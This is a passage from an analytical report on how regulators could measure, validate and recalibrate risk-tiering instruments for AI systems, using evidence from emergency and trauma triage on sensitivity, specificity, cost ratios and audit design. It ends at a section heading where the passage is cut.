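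Choosing a different instrument can matter more than choosing a different rater. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares several ways of rating software flaws and finds kappas between −0.01 and 0.03, which is no better than chance. Some of these instruments rate how severe a flaw is, while others rate how likely attackers are to use it. AI risk classifications also differ in what they measure. "High-risk" under the EU's list and "high impact" on Canada's score are different targets, whereas triage scales are all meant to measure urgency.

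### Scenarios for 1,000 AI systems

The table applies two hospital results to 1,000 imaginary AI systems: the Californian study's result for critical illness (66% sensitivity, 83% specificity) and the pooled result for short-term death from Wandl and colleagues (82% sensitivity, 71% specificity). The table's figures are hypothetical, since neither result comes from testing an AI instrument.

| Truly high-risk | Sensitivity / specificity | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Predictive value of the high tier |
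|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 66% / 83% | 33 | 17 | 162 | 17% |
| 50 (5%) | 82% / 71% | 41 | 9 | 276 | 13% |
| 100 (10%) | 66% / 83% | 66 | 34 | 153 | 30% |
| 100 (10%) | 82% / 71% | 82 | 18 | 261 | 24% |
| 300 (30%) | 66% / 83% | 198 | 102 | 119 | 62% |
| 300 (30%) | 82% / 71% | 246 | 54 | 203 | 55% |

The base rate, the share of AI systems that are actually high-risk, matters at least as much as the choice of hospital study. If 5% of systems are high-risk, about five in six flagged systems would be false alarms in the better case. If 30% are, most flags would be correct, but with the Californian figures about 15% of the systems in the low tier would be high-risk.

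Nobody knows the true base rate. US agencies labelled 445 of their 3,611 AI uses (about 12%) high-impact, according to counts by Government Executive and ExecutiveGov. Adding the 110 uses in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* that agencies moved out of the high tier would raise the share to 15%. But these are the agencies' own labels, and they could be wrong in either direction.

Agencies probably do not label systems the way nurses sort patients, since they flag only 12% as high-risk. At the Californian specificity of 83%, raters would flag 17% of systems even if none were truly high-risk, so the agencies' specificity is probably higher. Their sensitivity could be almost anything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are truly high-risk and agencies flag 123. If 45 of those flags are wrong, the other 78 are correct and sensitivity is 78%, but if 90 are wrong, sensitivity is only 33%.

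The differences between triage and AI tiering would change the hospital figures roughly as follows:

| Difference from triage | Effect on sensitivity | Effect on specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rater gains from a low tier | Down | Up |
| Less training and practice | Down | Down |
| Little feedback about outcomes | Down | Down |
| New or changing systems | Down | Down |
| More time, documents and follow-up questions | Up, if raters use them | Up, if raters use them |
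| Fewer later checks | None on the first rating | None on the first rating |

For providers that classify their own systems, a reasonable guess is a sensitivity of 50% to 70% and a specificity of 85% to 95%. Self-interest is the main reason to expect more missed risks and fewer false alarms than in hospitals. For trained, independent reviewers who can question the developer, a sensitivity of 70% to 85% and a specificity of 80% to 90% seem plausible, because the extra time and information could make up for their unfamiliarity with the cases. Some evidence supports the direction of these adjustments to the hospital figures, but their sizes are guesses.

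If 100 of 1,000 systems were high-risk, the providers would miss 30 to 50 of them and wrongly flag 45 to 135 others. The independent reviewers would miss 15 to 30 and wrongly flag 90 to 180. If an authority rechecked one in 20 of the systems that the providers had placed in the low tier, it would find only about two of the high-risk systems they had missed.

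## Weighing missed risks against false alarms

Independent reviewers would probably miss fewer high-risk AI systems than providers that rate their own products, but they would also raise more false alarms. Whether that is better overall depends on how much worse a miss (under-classification) is than a false alarm (over-classification).

### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a rater thinks a system has a probability p of being high-risk. C(under) is how much worse a miss is than classifying the system correctly, and C(over) is how much worse a false alarm is than classifying it correctly.

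- If the rater chooses the low tier, the expected cost is p × C(under).
- If the rater chooses the high tier, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(over).

The high tier is the better choice when the first cost is larger than the second. Rearranging the terms gives the cut-off:

choose the high tier if p > C(over) ÷ [C(over) + C(under)]

The cut-off depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to put a monetary value on either. If they are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the cut-off is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%.

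A 5% cut-off can be reasonable even when most of the systems it places in the high tier are false alarms. Suppose 100 systems each have a 6% chance of being high-risk. Placing them all in the high tier would cause about 94 false alarms, and nearly every provider could complain with good reason. The low tier would be worse, because about six high-risk systems would be missed, which is as bad as 120 false alarms.

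### Comparing two instruments

Most tiering instruments give a tier but no probability, so a regulator choosing between two of them has to compare their total errors. Instrument A, from the earlier example of 1,000 systems of which 100 are high-risk, has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Instrument B flags systems more readily, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%.

Instrument A misses 20 systems and raises 180 false alarms, while B misses five and raises 360. Choosing B avoids 15 misses but adds 180 false alarms, or 12 for each miss avoided. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than 12 times as harmful as a false alarm.

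The table shows the total harm from each choice, counting a false alarm as 1. It includes two policies that need no instrument.

| Cost of a miss | Everything in the low tier | Instrument A | Instrument B | Everything in the high tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **200** | 220 | 370 | 900 |
| 5 | 500 | **280** | 385 | 900 |
| 12 | 1,200 | **420** | **420** | 900 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 580 | **460** | 900 |
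| 150 | 15,000 | 3,180 | 1,110 | **900** |

The regulator would do better to use neither instrument if a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, or if it is 150 times as bad. In the first case, even a system that A flags is too likely to be harmless to justify the high tier, so no system belongs there. In the second, the five systems that B misses are too many, so it is better to put every system in the high tier.

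The break-even point also depends on the share of systems that are high-risk. If 5% were, B would be better only if a miss were more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If 30% were, it would need to be only about three times as bad. The *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, which compared tools that English ambulance crews could use, similarly identified four optimal tools and found that the choice among them depends on how common major trauma is and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

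### Net benefit

Medical researchers often express this comparison as net benefit, the measure used in decision curve analysis. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a wine importer's profit. Correctly flagged cases are the income, false alarms are the spending, and the cost ratio is the exchange rate between them:

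net benefit = (correct flags ÷ all cases) − (false alarms ÷ all cases) × [C(over) ÷ C(under)]

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the results are:

- Instrument A: 0.080 − 0.180 ÷ 20 = 0.071
- Instrument B: 0.095 − 0.360 ÷ 20 = 0.077
- Everything in the high tier: 0.100 − 0.900 ÷ 20 = 0.055
- Everything in the low tier: 0

Using B has the same net benefit as finding 77 high-risk systems per 1,000 with no false alarms, compared with 71 for A. Net benefit always gives the same ranking as total costs, but it is easier to interpret because its unit is a correctly flagged case.

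A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cut-offs, because people weigh the two errors differently. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. That is a cut-off of 10%, at which a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with young children might want a lower cut-off, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures might want a higher one.

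### How trauma services set the balance

Ambulance crews have to decide whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre, which is equipped for severe injuries, or to an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre. For that reason, US trauma systems accept many more false alarms than misses, with targets of at most 5% undertriage (misses) and at most 35% overtriage (false alarms).

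Few systems seem to come close to the first target. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found undertriage of 14% to 34% and overtriage of 12% to 31%. Crews were generally within the limit for overtriage but well over the limit for undertriage, which is the more serious error under these targets.

"Overtriage" can also mean either the share of minor cases that are treated as serious or the share of cases treated as serious that are minor. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28,494 adults in Ontario with minor injuries went straight to a trauma centre. They made up 12.3% of all adults with minor injuries but 52.9% of the patients arriving at trauma centres. Instrument A's 180 false alarms are 20% of the systems that are not high-risk and 69% of the systems it flags. A 35% limit on overtriage would be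 ambiguous unless the regulator said which percentage it meant.

The targets are partly a matter of convention. The American College of Surgeons lowered its recommended overtriage range in 2014 from 30–50% to 25–35%, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*. In England, *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) describes the best balance between sensitivity and specificity as unknown. *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a comparison of British and international trauma tools, found that none stated a target balance. Older tools favoured sensitivity, while newer ones seem to favour specificity, perhaps because economic studies found that very sensitive triage sends too many people to trauma centres to be cost-effective.

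Individual rules are easier to judge than a whole tool. The study of the alarm criteria took place at a Swiss trauma centre and estimated what would happen if the hospital changed its rules for calling the trauma team:

| Change to the rules | False alarms avoided | Extra misses | False alarms avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop calling the team for car and truck passengers because of the type of accident alone | 257 | 8 | 32 |
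| Call the team for reduced consciousness only when it is more severe | 28 | 9 | 3 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should make the first change and reject the second. The developers of an AI questionnaire could test each question this way, by counting how many systems would change tier without it and how many of those were truly high-risk.

### What mistriage does to patients

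Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) followed up their study of Californian emergency departments with *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, which measured what happened to patients whom nurses had assigned the wrong urgency level. After adjustment for other differences, seriously ill patients with too low a level waited eight minutes longer for care than those with the right one. Patients with minor problems and too high a level waited three minutes longer than similar patients with the right one, and stayed 42 minutes longer in total.

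An average delay of eight minutes is fairly short, but a few people may have waited much longer, and even a short delay is dangerous for someone who can't breathe. The 42 minutes show that overtriage can be bad for the overtriaged patient too. This may be because patients in the higher levels get more tests and miss the faster route that many hospitals have for minor problems.

Undertriage appears more harmful in trauma care. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* reports that 19% of undertriaged patients died within 30 days, compared with 16% of correctly triaged ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the undertriaged patients had less severe injuries, and at equal severity their odds of death were 2.34 times as high. The study was observational, so factors other than triage may explain part of the increase.

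The harm from a missed risk therefore depends on what happens afterwards. AI systems in the low tier get fewer later checks than patients do, so the Californian delays are a poor guide to the harm from missing a risk in an AI system.

### When false alarms cost lives

After a bombing, a patient sent for immediate care who doesn't need it can take a bed or a surgeon from someone who is dying. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, compiled data on ten bombings, or groups of bombings, between 1969 and 1995. Overtriage, here the share of people sent for immediate care who were not critically injured, ranged from 8% to 80%. The death rate among critically injured survivors ranged from 0% to 37% and rose with overtriage (correlation 0.92).

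The two extremes were the pub bombings in Guildford, England, and the attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut. In Guildford, only two of the 24 people sent for immediate care did not need it, and none of the 22 critically injured survivors died. In Beirut, 80% of the people sent for immediate care did not need it, and seven of the 19 critically injured survivors died.

Beirut also shows why the correlation does not prove that overtriage causes deaths. Six of the seven had to wait more than six hours for rescue and treatment. Frykberg acknowledges that in remote places such as Beirut and Cu Chi in Vietnam, medics had to evacuate everyone over long distances, which both raises overtriage and delays treatment. Leaving out both places lowers the correlation only slightly, to about 0.90, so remoteness is not the whole explanation. But the numbers are very small, and the death rate for London's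 Old Bailey bombing is 25% because one of four critically injured people died.

Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, used a computer simulation and found that the link between overtriage and deaths could be positive, negative or mixed, depending on why overtriage rose. For example, triage officers who lower their cut-off send more people with minor injuries for immediate care, but they also miss fewer critical patients. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity mattered more than the overtriage rate.

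In a commentary under the same title, Armstrong, Hammond, Frykberg and colleagues objected that the simulated patients arrived in an orderly sequence, which almost never happens in a real disaster. They also noted that deaths did rise in the simulation when extra patients with minor injuries arrived. But they accepted that hospitals had coped better with overtriage in recent urban attacks, for reasons that remain unclear.

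The two groups disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both would expect a false alarm to do little harm when beds are free and considerable harm when none are, so a cut-off that suits a quiet day may be wrong in a crisis. Several UK ambulance services changed their trauma tools during the COVID-19 pandemic to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and *‘Endless variation on a theme’* notes that the services kept the new tools afterwards.

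### Who pays for each error in AI

If an agency wrongly places a biased hiring tool in the low tier, the applicants it unfairly ranks low suffer most of the harm. The provider may face a fine or bad publicity, but only if someone discovers the mistake. If the agency wrongly places a harmless tool in the high tier, the provider pays for documents and tests, the agency waits longer for the tool, and reviewers have less time for other work.

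This split gives even an honest provider a different cut-off from everyone else's. Suppose a false alarm costs the provider €50,000, and a miss costs €1 million in total, of which the provider bears an average of €50,000 in fines and lost business. A miss then costs society 20 times as much as a false alarm, so society's cut-off is about 5%. The two errors cost the provider the same, so its cut-off is 50%. If the provider and the regulator agree that a system has a 30% chance of being high-risk, the provider will still prefer the low tier and the regulator the high one.

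Larger fines would narrow that gap, but only in proportion to the chance of discovery. If authorities find one in 20 misclassified systems, the fine would have to be 20 times the harm that the provider ignores to close the gap.

### When reviewers have too many files

Suppose an authority can properly review only 200 of the 1,000 systems each year and picks them at random from the high tier. Instrument A puts 260 systems in that tier and B puts 455.

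| Reviews per year | High-risk systems reviewed with A | High-risk systems reviewed with B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62 | 42 |
| 260 | 80 | 54 |
| 455 | 80 | 95 |

With 200 reviews, the authority finds a third fewer high-risk systems using B, the more sensitive instrument, because more of the reviews go to false alarms. It finds more with B only if it can review at least 384 systems.

A full queue also makes false alarms more harmful relative to misses. With instrument A and 200 reviews, every four additional false alarms keep about one high-risk system from being reviewed, on average. A miss is then at most about four times as harmful as a false alarm, even if it was 20 times as harmful when reviewers had time to spare.

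The authority could instead skim all 455 files, but each would get less than half the time it needs. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in four out of five files may also start to expect nothing wrong in the next file.

Ranking the systems in the high tier would avoid much of this loss. If an instrument produces a score, as Canada's does, the authority can start with the highest scores, and lowering the cut-off only adds files to the end of the queue. A yes-or-no list like the EU's doesn't rank systems, so the authority would need a second quick check to decide where to start.

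### The argument over low cut-offs

People who want low cut-offs point out that a false alarm is usually reversible. The provider can ask for a review, and the authority can lower the system's risk class. The harm from a miss may be permanent, as when a faulty system leads to a refused asylum claim or a death. Misses are also harder to notice, because the provider has no reason to complain. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it treated its models as having crossed a threshold because its tests could no longer rule out that they had.

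Their critics reply that compliance costs are real losses too. A small company might drop a useful product, and the people it would have helped would never get it. With a cut-off of 5%, up to 19 out of 20 systems just above it are harmless, and their providers may learn to treat the paperwork as a formality and paste in the same answers. If providers of dangerous systems do the same, the high tier loses much of its value.

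Irreversible harm is a good reason to weigh a missed risk much more heavily than a false alarm, but not infinitely more. As the relative weight of a miss grows, the cut-off for the high tier approaches zero, until every system is in that tier and the dangerous ones get no more attention than the rest. The critics' argument about paperwork is weak if a high-tier rating leads only to a closer look, but it gets stronger as the duties attached to the rating get heavier.

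Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the high tier should involve. Vickers and colleagues consider a cut-off of 2% or 3% hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause a serious infection, but plausible for a much safer skin biopsy. A regulator could likewise set a lower cut-off for a follow-up call to the developer than for a full audit. If missing a high-risk system is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the call is worthwhile above a 1% chance of high risk. If a miss is only ten times as bad as an unnecessary audit, the audit is worthwhile above about 9%.

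### If nobody knows the cost ratio

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure the harm from missed risks and false alarms. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, accepts that the gains and losses from medical decisions are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Measuring them is even harder for AI systems, because a regulator would have to compare the harm of delaying a product with the harm of unfairly rejecting an applicant. High-risk systems also differ greatly, so applying a single ratio to all of them means treating a biased hiring tool and a faulty medical device as equally bad.

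The usual reply is that every cut-off implies a ratio, whether or not anyone states it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, a regulator that chooses instrument A over B on these figures is treating a miss as no more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If its officials say in public that a miss is 50 times as bad, they should have chosen B by that ratio.

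This reply correctly shows that a regulator can't avoid the judgement, but it doesn't show which ratio is right.

A rough range for the ratio is often enough. B is the best of the four choices in the table at any ratio between 12 and 108, so an official who puts the ratio at 15 and one who puts it at 100 can both choose B. If their estimates run from 5 to 50, they only need to decide whether a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues insist that people should agree on a reasonable range before they look at the results. Otherwise, an agency could pick whichever ratio favours the instrument it already uses.

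The reply is hard to apply to AI, because working out the implied ratio requires knowing how likely a system at the cut-off is to be high-risk. The man in the biopsy example knows that his risk is 20%, but a Canadian department whose system scores 51% knows only that the system received 51% of the available points. That score could correspond to a 5% or a 50% chance of serious harm. If the chance is 5%, using the cut-off for Level III implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 50%, the cut-off implies that they are equally bad.

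## How to validate and recalibrate a tiering instrument

Validating a tiering instrument means examining real systems with a given score and counting how many are high-risk. This is the only way to find out whether a score of 51% means a 5% or a 50% chance of serious harm. If the tiers don't match the risks, the instrument needs to be recalibrated by changing its questions, weights or cut-offs.

Medical researchers have checklists for validation, and most of the questions apply to AI systems too. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), based on guidelines that Kottner and colleagues published in 2011, has 15 items for studies of agreement. QUADAS-2 is a form for finding sources of bias in studies of accuracy, and *The Quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Wright, 2015) reproduces most of it. The table paraphrases some of the checklists'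 items.

| Checklist | Question | In a study of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| QUADAS-2 | Did the researchers take a random sample, or every case in order? | Draw systems by lot from a register |
| QUADAS-2 | Did they fix the cut-off in advance? | Don't pick the cut-off that makes the results look best |
| QUADAS-2 | Did each side judge without knowing the other's answer? | Hide the tier from the experts, and the experts' verdict from the raters |
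| QUADAS-2 | Did every case get the same reference standard? | Examine low-tier systems as thoroughly as high-tier ones |
| GRRAS | Who were the raters, and what training did they have? | Recruit project managers if project managers will fill in the form |
| GRRAS | Did the raters work independently? | Keep them from discussing the systems |

The University of Bristol now recommends a newer version, QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. Reviewers using it first describe the ideal trial, then judge how far each real study falls short of it. For an AI questionnaire, the ideal trial might have every provider classify its own systems, then have experts with unlimited time and access examine them all. A regulator could plan a cheaper study by deciding which parts of that ideal to give up.

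### What the tier is supposed to mean

A study of the EU's rule list could check a system's tier against its legal classification or against how dangerous the system is. The law exempts a tool that only reformats CVs, so a rater who exempts it is legally correct. But if the tool often drops part of a CV, experts might conclude that it seriously harms applicants, and the same answer would be a miss when checked against danger.

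The legal check tests the raters and the wording, and the danger check also tests the list itself. Researchers who mix the two can't tell whether to retrain the raters or change the law. They should therefore choose one as the main reference standard before the study starts, and report the other separately if they have the resources.

### How many systems to sample

The sample has to contain enough truly high-risk systems, because only those count towards sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is:

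high-risk systems needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

Researchers who expect a sensitivity near 90% and want to measure it to within 5 percentage points need 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 139 high-risk systems. If 10% of systems are high-risk, they would have to draw about 1,390 systems at random to find that many.

| Expected sensitivity | Margin | High-risk systems needed | Random systems at a 10% base rate |
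|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±5 points | 139 | 1,390 |
| 90% | ±10 points | 35 | 350 |
| 70% | ±5 points | 323 | 3,230 |
| 70% | ±10 points | 81 | 810 |

If the base rate were 5%, the figures in the last column would double. Specificity is much easier to measure, because about 1,250 of the same 1,390 systems would not be high-risk, which is enough to estimate a specificity near 90% to within 2 percentage points.

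Few agencies have 1,390 AI systems, so most would have to pool theirs with other agencies. The US government's 2025 inventory of 3,611 uses would be large enough. Expert time is the bigger obstacle. If three experts each spent half a day on every system, reviewing all 1,390 would take 2,085 working days.

A random sample may contain few borderline systems, which are the ones raters disagree on. Researchers should add a second set of these, such as 60 systems whose providers had asked the regulator for advice or whose scores were within three points of a cut-off. They should report the results for this set separately, because combining it with the random sample would make the instrument look worse than it is in ordinary use.

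The sample also has to include systems that nobody has classified. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, studied 418,025 visits to a Boston emergency department after excluding nearly 7,000 that had no recorded ESI level. Among patients aged 18 to 64, these unrated visits made up 1.5% of the total but 14.5% of the deaths and early intensive care admissions. Some of those patients may have been too ill for staff to stop and record a level. AI systems can go unrated for worse reasons, so researchers should also look for unrated systems in procurement records and software contracts.

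### Raters and a panel that can't see their answers

To measure agreement, at least three raters should classify each system. They should have the same training that real users will have. For some systems, each rater should question the developer separately, because raters who work from the same file all lack the information it omits.

Gerke, Möller and colleagues, in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, advise researchers to settle the main statistical questions while planning a study. One reason is that agreement is hard to measure precisely. The two raters who sorted 100 AI systems in the earlier example had a kappa of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.52. With 400 systems and the same pattern of answers, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.37.

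A panel of experts supplies the reference standard. Its members should see the full technical documents, try the system and question the people who built it. They should not see the tier or fill in the questionnaire themselves, because the study would then partly compare the instrument with itself. Hiding the tier may mean blacking out parts of the documents.

Each expert should give a verdict alone before the panel discusses the system. The share of systems on which the experts agree at this stage shows how good the reference standard is, and a rater can hardly be expected to agree with the panel more often than its members agree with each other. In the study by Sax and colleagues, the clinicians who checked the algorithm had also written its definitions. An AI study should use different people for the two jobs.

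The panel will be unable to judge some systems. Dropping those systems would remove the hardest cases and make the instrument look better. The researchers can instead calculate sensitivity twice, first assuming that none of them is high-risk and then that all of them are. Suppose raters put 80 of 100 high-risk systems in the high tier, and the low tier also contains ten systems that the panel could not judge. Sensitivity is 80% under the first assumption and 73% (80 of 110) under the second.

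If a provider fixes its hiring tool between the rating and the panel's review, the panel will examine a safer product and might wrongly conclude that the rater exaggerated the risk. The researchers should keep a copy of the software and documents from the day of the rating.

### What to report, then repeating the study in live use

The report should include the full table of who chose which tier, so that readers can calculate agreement for each tier. It should also give sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and predictive values for the base rate in ordinary use.

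A validation study should also give the number of missed systems per 1,000, because sensitivity alone can mislead. In the Boston data, nurses put 14.0% of the critically ill younger adults in levels 3 to 5, compared with 11.1% of those aged 80 or over. By that measure, they did better with the older patients. But critical illness was more than three times as common in the older group, so the nurses missed about 14 critically ill patients per 1,000 visits in that group and about 6 per 1,000 among younger adults.

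Volunteers in a study have nothing to gain from a low tier, so the researchers should repeat the test once the instrument is in use. The simplest way is to have independent raters redo a random sample of real classifications. If the study's raters put 26% of systems in the high tier and providers later put only 12% of similar systems there, the providers are probably answering differently because a high tier now costs them money.

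### Auditing the low tier at random

An authority naturally spends its time on the high tier. Suppose it applies instrument A, with its sensitivity and specificity of 80%, to 1,000 systems and reviews only the 260 placed in the high tier. It finds 80 high-risk systems. Because it knows of no others, it could report that the instrument caught 80 out of 80, a sensitivity of 100%.

Now suppose it also draws 74 of the 740 low-tier systems at random, and the panel finds that two are high-risk. Each audited system represents ten, so the low tier probably contains about 20 high-risk systems. Sensitivity is then 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%.

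This design can also serve as the whole validation study, since it requires 334 reviews instead of 1,000. But the resulting sensitivity estimate is rough. Finding two high-risk systems among 74 could mean there are anywhere from about three to nearly 70 in the whole low tier, so the true sensitivity could be from about 54% to 96%. If the authority audited half the tier and found ten, that range would narrow to between about 71% and 86%. Even if it found none among 74, the tier could still contain around 30.

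The authority has to randomly select the systems it audits. If it audited only those that had drawn complaints, it might find more high-risk systems per review, but it could not use the result to estimate how many there are overall. It would also keep missing the kind of system that nobody complains about. Targeted reviews are still worth doing, as long as the authority keeps their results out of the estimate.

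### Incidents, complaints and later assessments

Outcomes would be better evidence than a panel's verdict, which is still an opinion. But harm from AI can appear late or stay hidden, so researchers need proxy measures for it, as they do for how urgently hospital patients need care.

Incident reports are the most direct evidence for validating a tiering instrument, but they can make it look more accurate than it is, because providers of high-tier systems often have a duty to report. Suppose ten systems in each tier cause serious harm, and providers report 80% of the cases in the high tier but only 20% of those in the low tier. The authority would receive eight reports from the high tier and two from the low tier, and would conclude that the instrument had placed 80% of the harmful systems in the high tier when it had placed only half of them there.

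Safeguards bias the count in the other direction. If the high tier's duties work, they prevent some of the harm, and systems that belonged in that tier will look harmless afterwards. Researchers should therefore also count near misses and faults that the safeguards caught.

Complaints arrive sooner than incident reports, but people complain only if they know that a system affected them and have somewhere to complain to. Complaints are most useful for comparing similar systems, such as two benefit-claim tools that send people the same notice. Successful appeals against a system's decisions are stronger evidence than complaints, because someone has reviewed each case.

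Later full assessments are probably the best of these stand-ins. They can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, and assessors can apply the same standard to every system. But they normally cover only the high tier, so they don't detect risky systems that were wrongly placed in the low tier unless the authority also assesses a random sample of low-tier systems.

### Three ways to change an instrument

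If the validation results are poor, a regulator could reword a question, move a cut-off or change what a tier requires. These changes have different effects, so the regulator should test each one differently.

| Change | Example | Can old answers be reused? | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a question | Define "substantially assists" | No, because raters may now answer differently | Agreement and accuracy, with new ratings |
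| Move a cut-off | Start Level III at 45% instead of 51% | Yes, by recalculating the tiers | Misses and false alarms at the new cut-off |
| Change what a tier requires | Add an outside review to Level II | Yes, but future answers may change | Whether providers start to avoid the tier |

Rewording a question is the right remedy if raters disagree about it or agree on a wrong reading of it. Moving the cut-off won't fix those problems, but it suits an instrument that ranks systems well and has its cut-off in the wrong place.

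Changing the duties attached to a tier does not at first change the instrument's sensitivity or specificity. But heavier duties make a false alarm more burdensome, so the best cut-off may move. Heavier duties also give providers more reason to aim for the tier below.

Adding questions can also move systems between tiers, even if the cut-offs stay the same. The older online version of Canada's assessment had around 80 questions, and the current one has 106. Suppose an earlier version had a maximum of 144 points and a system scored 75, or 52%, which is Level III. If a revision raised the maximum to 169 and the system scored nothing on the new questions, its score would fall to 44%, which is Level II. These scores are invented, but the same shift can happen with any instrument that divides the score by the maximum.

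### If high-risk systems become more common

Sometimes the instrument is unchanged but the systems are not. If a score used to mean a 5% chance of being high-risk and the share of high-risk systems doubles, the same score now means something worse. The correction uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

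Suppose the base rate rises from 10% to 20%:

1. At 10%, the odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. At 20%, they are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25.
2. The multiplier is 0.25 ÷ 0.111, or 2.25.
3. A risk of 5% has odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.0526. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 0.118.
4. Converting back, 0.118 ÷ 1.118 is about 11%.

A regulator that wants the high tier to include every system with at least a 5% risk would have to lower its cut-off to the score that used to correspond to a 2.3% risk. If it kept the old cut-off, the share of high-risk systems in instrument A's low tier would rise from 2.7% to 5.9%.

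The formula assumes that only the mix of systems has changed, so high-risk systems and other systems each get the same spread of scores as before. We can use Nguyen's figures to test this assumption on patients. Death or early intensive care followed 3.9% of visits by people aged 18 to 64 and 12.7% of visits by people aged 80 or over, which gives a multiplier of about 3.6. The table applies this multiplier to the risk at each ESI level. We calculated some of these risks from the published counts.

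| ESI level | Risk at 18 to 64 | Predicted risk at 80 or over | Actual risk at 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 59% | 47% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 22% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The correction is right for level 3 but much too high for levels 1 and 2, because nurses also triaged the older patients differently. Among patients who did not become critically ill, nurses put about half of the older ones in levels 1 and 2, compared with 31% of the younger ones. Those extra false alarms lowered the share of older patients in each level who became critically ill.

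AI raters could change in the same way. If hiring tools became more dangerous and the news covered it heavily, raters might also become more cautious about harmless ones. The formula is good enough for a first adjustment, but the regulator should check the new cut-off on a fresh random sample.

### What happened when the ESI changed

The ESI has been through five versions since 1999. The *ESI Implementation Handbook* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2020) reports that version 2 added criteria for children and version 3 drew on feedback from the first seven hospitals.

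Nurses using the Emergency Severity Index had noticed that some level 2 patients could wait ten minutes and others could not wait at all. Tanabe, Travers and colleagues (2005), in *Refining Emergency Severity Index Triage Criteria*, followed 589 level 2 patients and found that 117 of them, about a fifth, received an immediate lifesaving intervention. The best predictor was the triage nurse's own judgement that the patient needed one. The developers therefore widened level 1 in version 4. For example, a patient who is still breathing but needs a breathing tube is classified as level 1 instead of level 2, according to *Chapter 3. Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index* in the version 4 handbook.

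This is a good way to revise an instrument, because the change addressed an error that researchers had already found. It is much less clear that the change worked. In the Californian study, which used only version 4, nurses still assigned level 2 to 47% of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour. But those patients made up only about 1.4% of everyone in level 2, compared with the fifth that Tanabe and colleagues had found. The two studies defined lifesaving interventions differently and took place in different hospitals, so we can't tell from these figures whether version 4 was an improvement. Testing that would require the same reference standard before and after the change.

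Version 5 followed in 2023. Besides removing the two questions that had led nurses to think about free beds, it added clearer wording and material on bias, along with a new course exam, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations* (2023). The handbook's preface describes the algorithm as "fundamentally unchanged", but some cut-offs moved:

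| Patient | Heart rate limit in version 4 | Heart rate limit in version 5 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year-old | 160 | 140 | More children flagged |
| Four-year-old | 140 | 120 | More children flagged |
| Ten-year-old | 100 | 120 | Fewer children flagged |

The new limits may well be better, because they come from standard tables of normal vital signs, and a heart rate of 110 is ordinary in a ten-year-old. But no published study seems to have compared nurses' accuracy with versions 4 and 5. The 59% accuracy figure that the Emergency Nurses Association quotes in the handbook comes from studies of earlier versions. The shorter 2023 edition also omits the 2020 handbook's chapter on quality indicators and collecting triage data.

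The Emergency Nurses Association keeps a public record of smaller corrections in its *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025). In May 2023, for example, it removed a stray "less than" sign from in front of "1–12 months" in the table of limits. Users of an AI questionnaire would benefit from a similar list, since a single symbol can change which cases a rule covers.

### An improvement that wore off

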